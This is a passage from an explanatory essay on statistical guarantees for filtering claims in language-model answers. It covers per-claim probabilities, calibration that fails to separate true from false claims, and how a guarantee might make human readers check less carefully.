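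They say much less about whether the whole answer is right. If the probabilities are exact for the answer in question,

$$\max_j\,(1-p_j) \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(V \ge 1) \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\ \sum_j (1-p_j)\Big).$$

If each of 20 claims has at least a 95% probability of being correct, the expected share of false claims is at most 5%, but the probability that at least one is false can be as high as 100%. Probabilities for single claims can therefore replace false-claim-rate control for someone who uses the claims separately, but they can't replace an all-claims-correct guarantee.

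Calibrated probabilities may also fail to separate true claims from false ones. Mohandas gives the example of a model that is wrong 10% of the time and assigns 90% confidence to every output. The model is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence cutoff could reduce its error rate below 10% without rejecting everything. Something similar may have happened with Mistral in Liu and Wu's experiment. After Platt scaling, two quite different confidence scores had almost the same mean squared error, 0.174 and 0.175. A constant probability of 77% would do about as well if 77% of the claims were true.

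### How checking changes the comparison

The calculations so far hold the reader's behaviour fixed, but a guarantee may change how carefully people check. If they check less carefully, filtering can remove errors from the text and still increase the number that readers believe. Suppose an unfiltered answer has two false claims and a wary reader catches 60% of them, so the reader believes 0.8 false claims on average. If filtering leaves one false claim, but the guarantee reassures the reader, who then catches only 10% of such errors, the average rises to 0.9.

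Deleting claims could also remove useful warnings, because a reader who notices an absurd claim may doubt the rest of the answer. The claims that a filter removes first are probably among the easiest to recognise as false. Marking claims with probabilities keeps the warning, but the reader has to interpret 20 numbers. A program that acts on every claim above a cutoff has neither problem, so the error rates after filtering indicate harm better for such a program than for a human reader.

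Tests by Mohri and Hashimoto, Cherian and colleagues, and Prinster and colleagues measured how many claims survived filtering and how many were false, so they don't settle which guarantee human readers need. A direct test would give people the same answers filtered under each guarantee, with thresholds set to keep equal amounts of text, and count the claims they checked and the wrong decisions they made. OpenAI advises users to double-check GPT-5.2's answers for anything critical. If a guarantee led users to stop checking, it would have to be strict enough to make up for the errors they would have caught.
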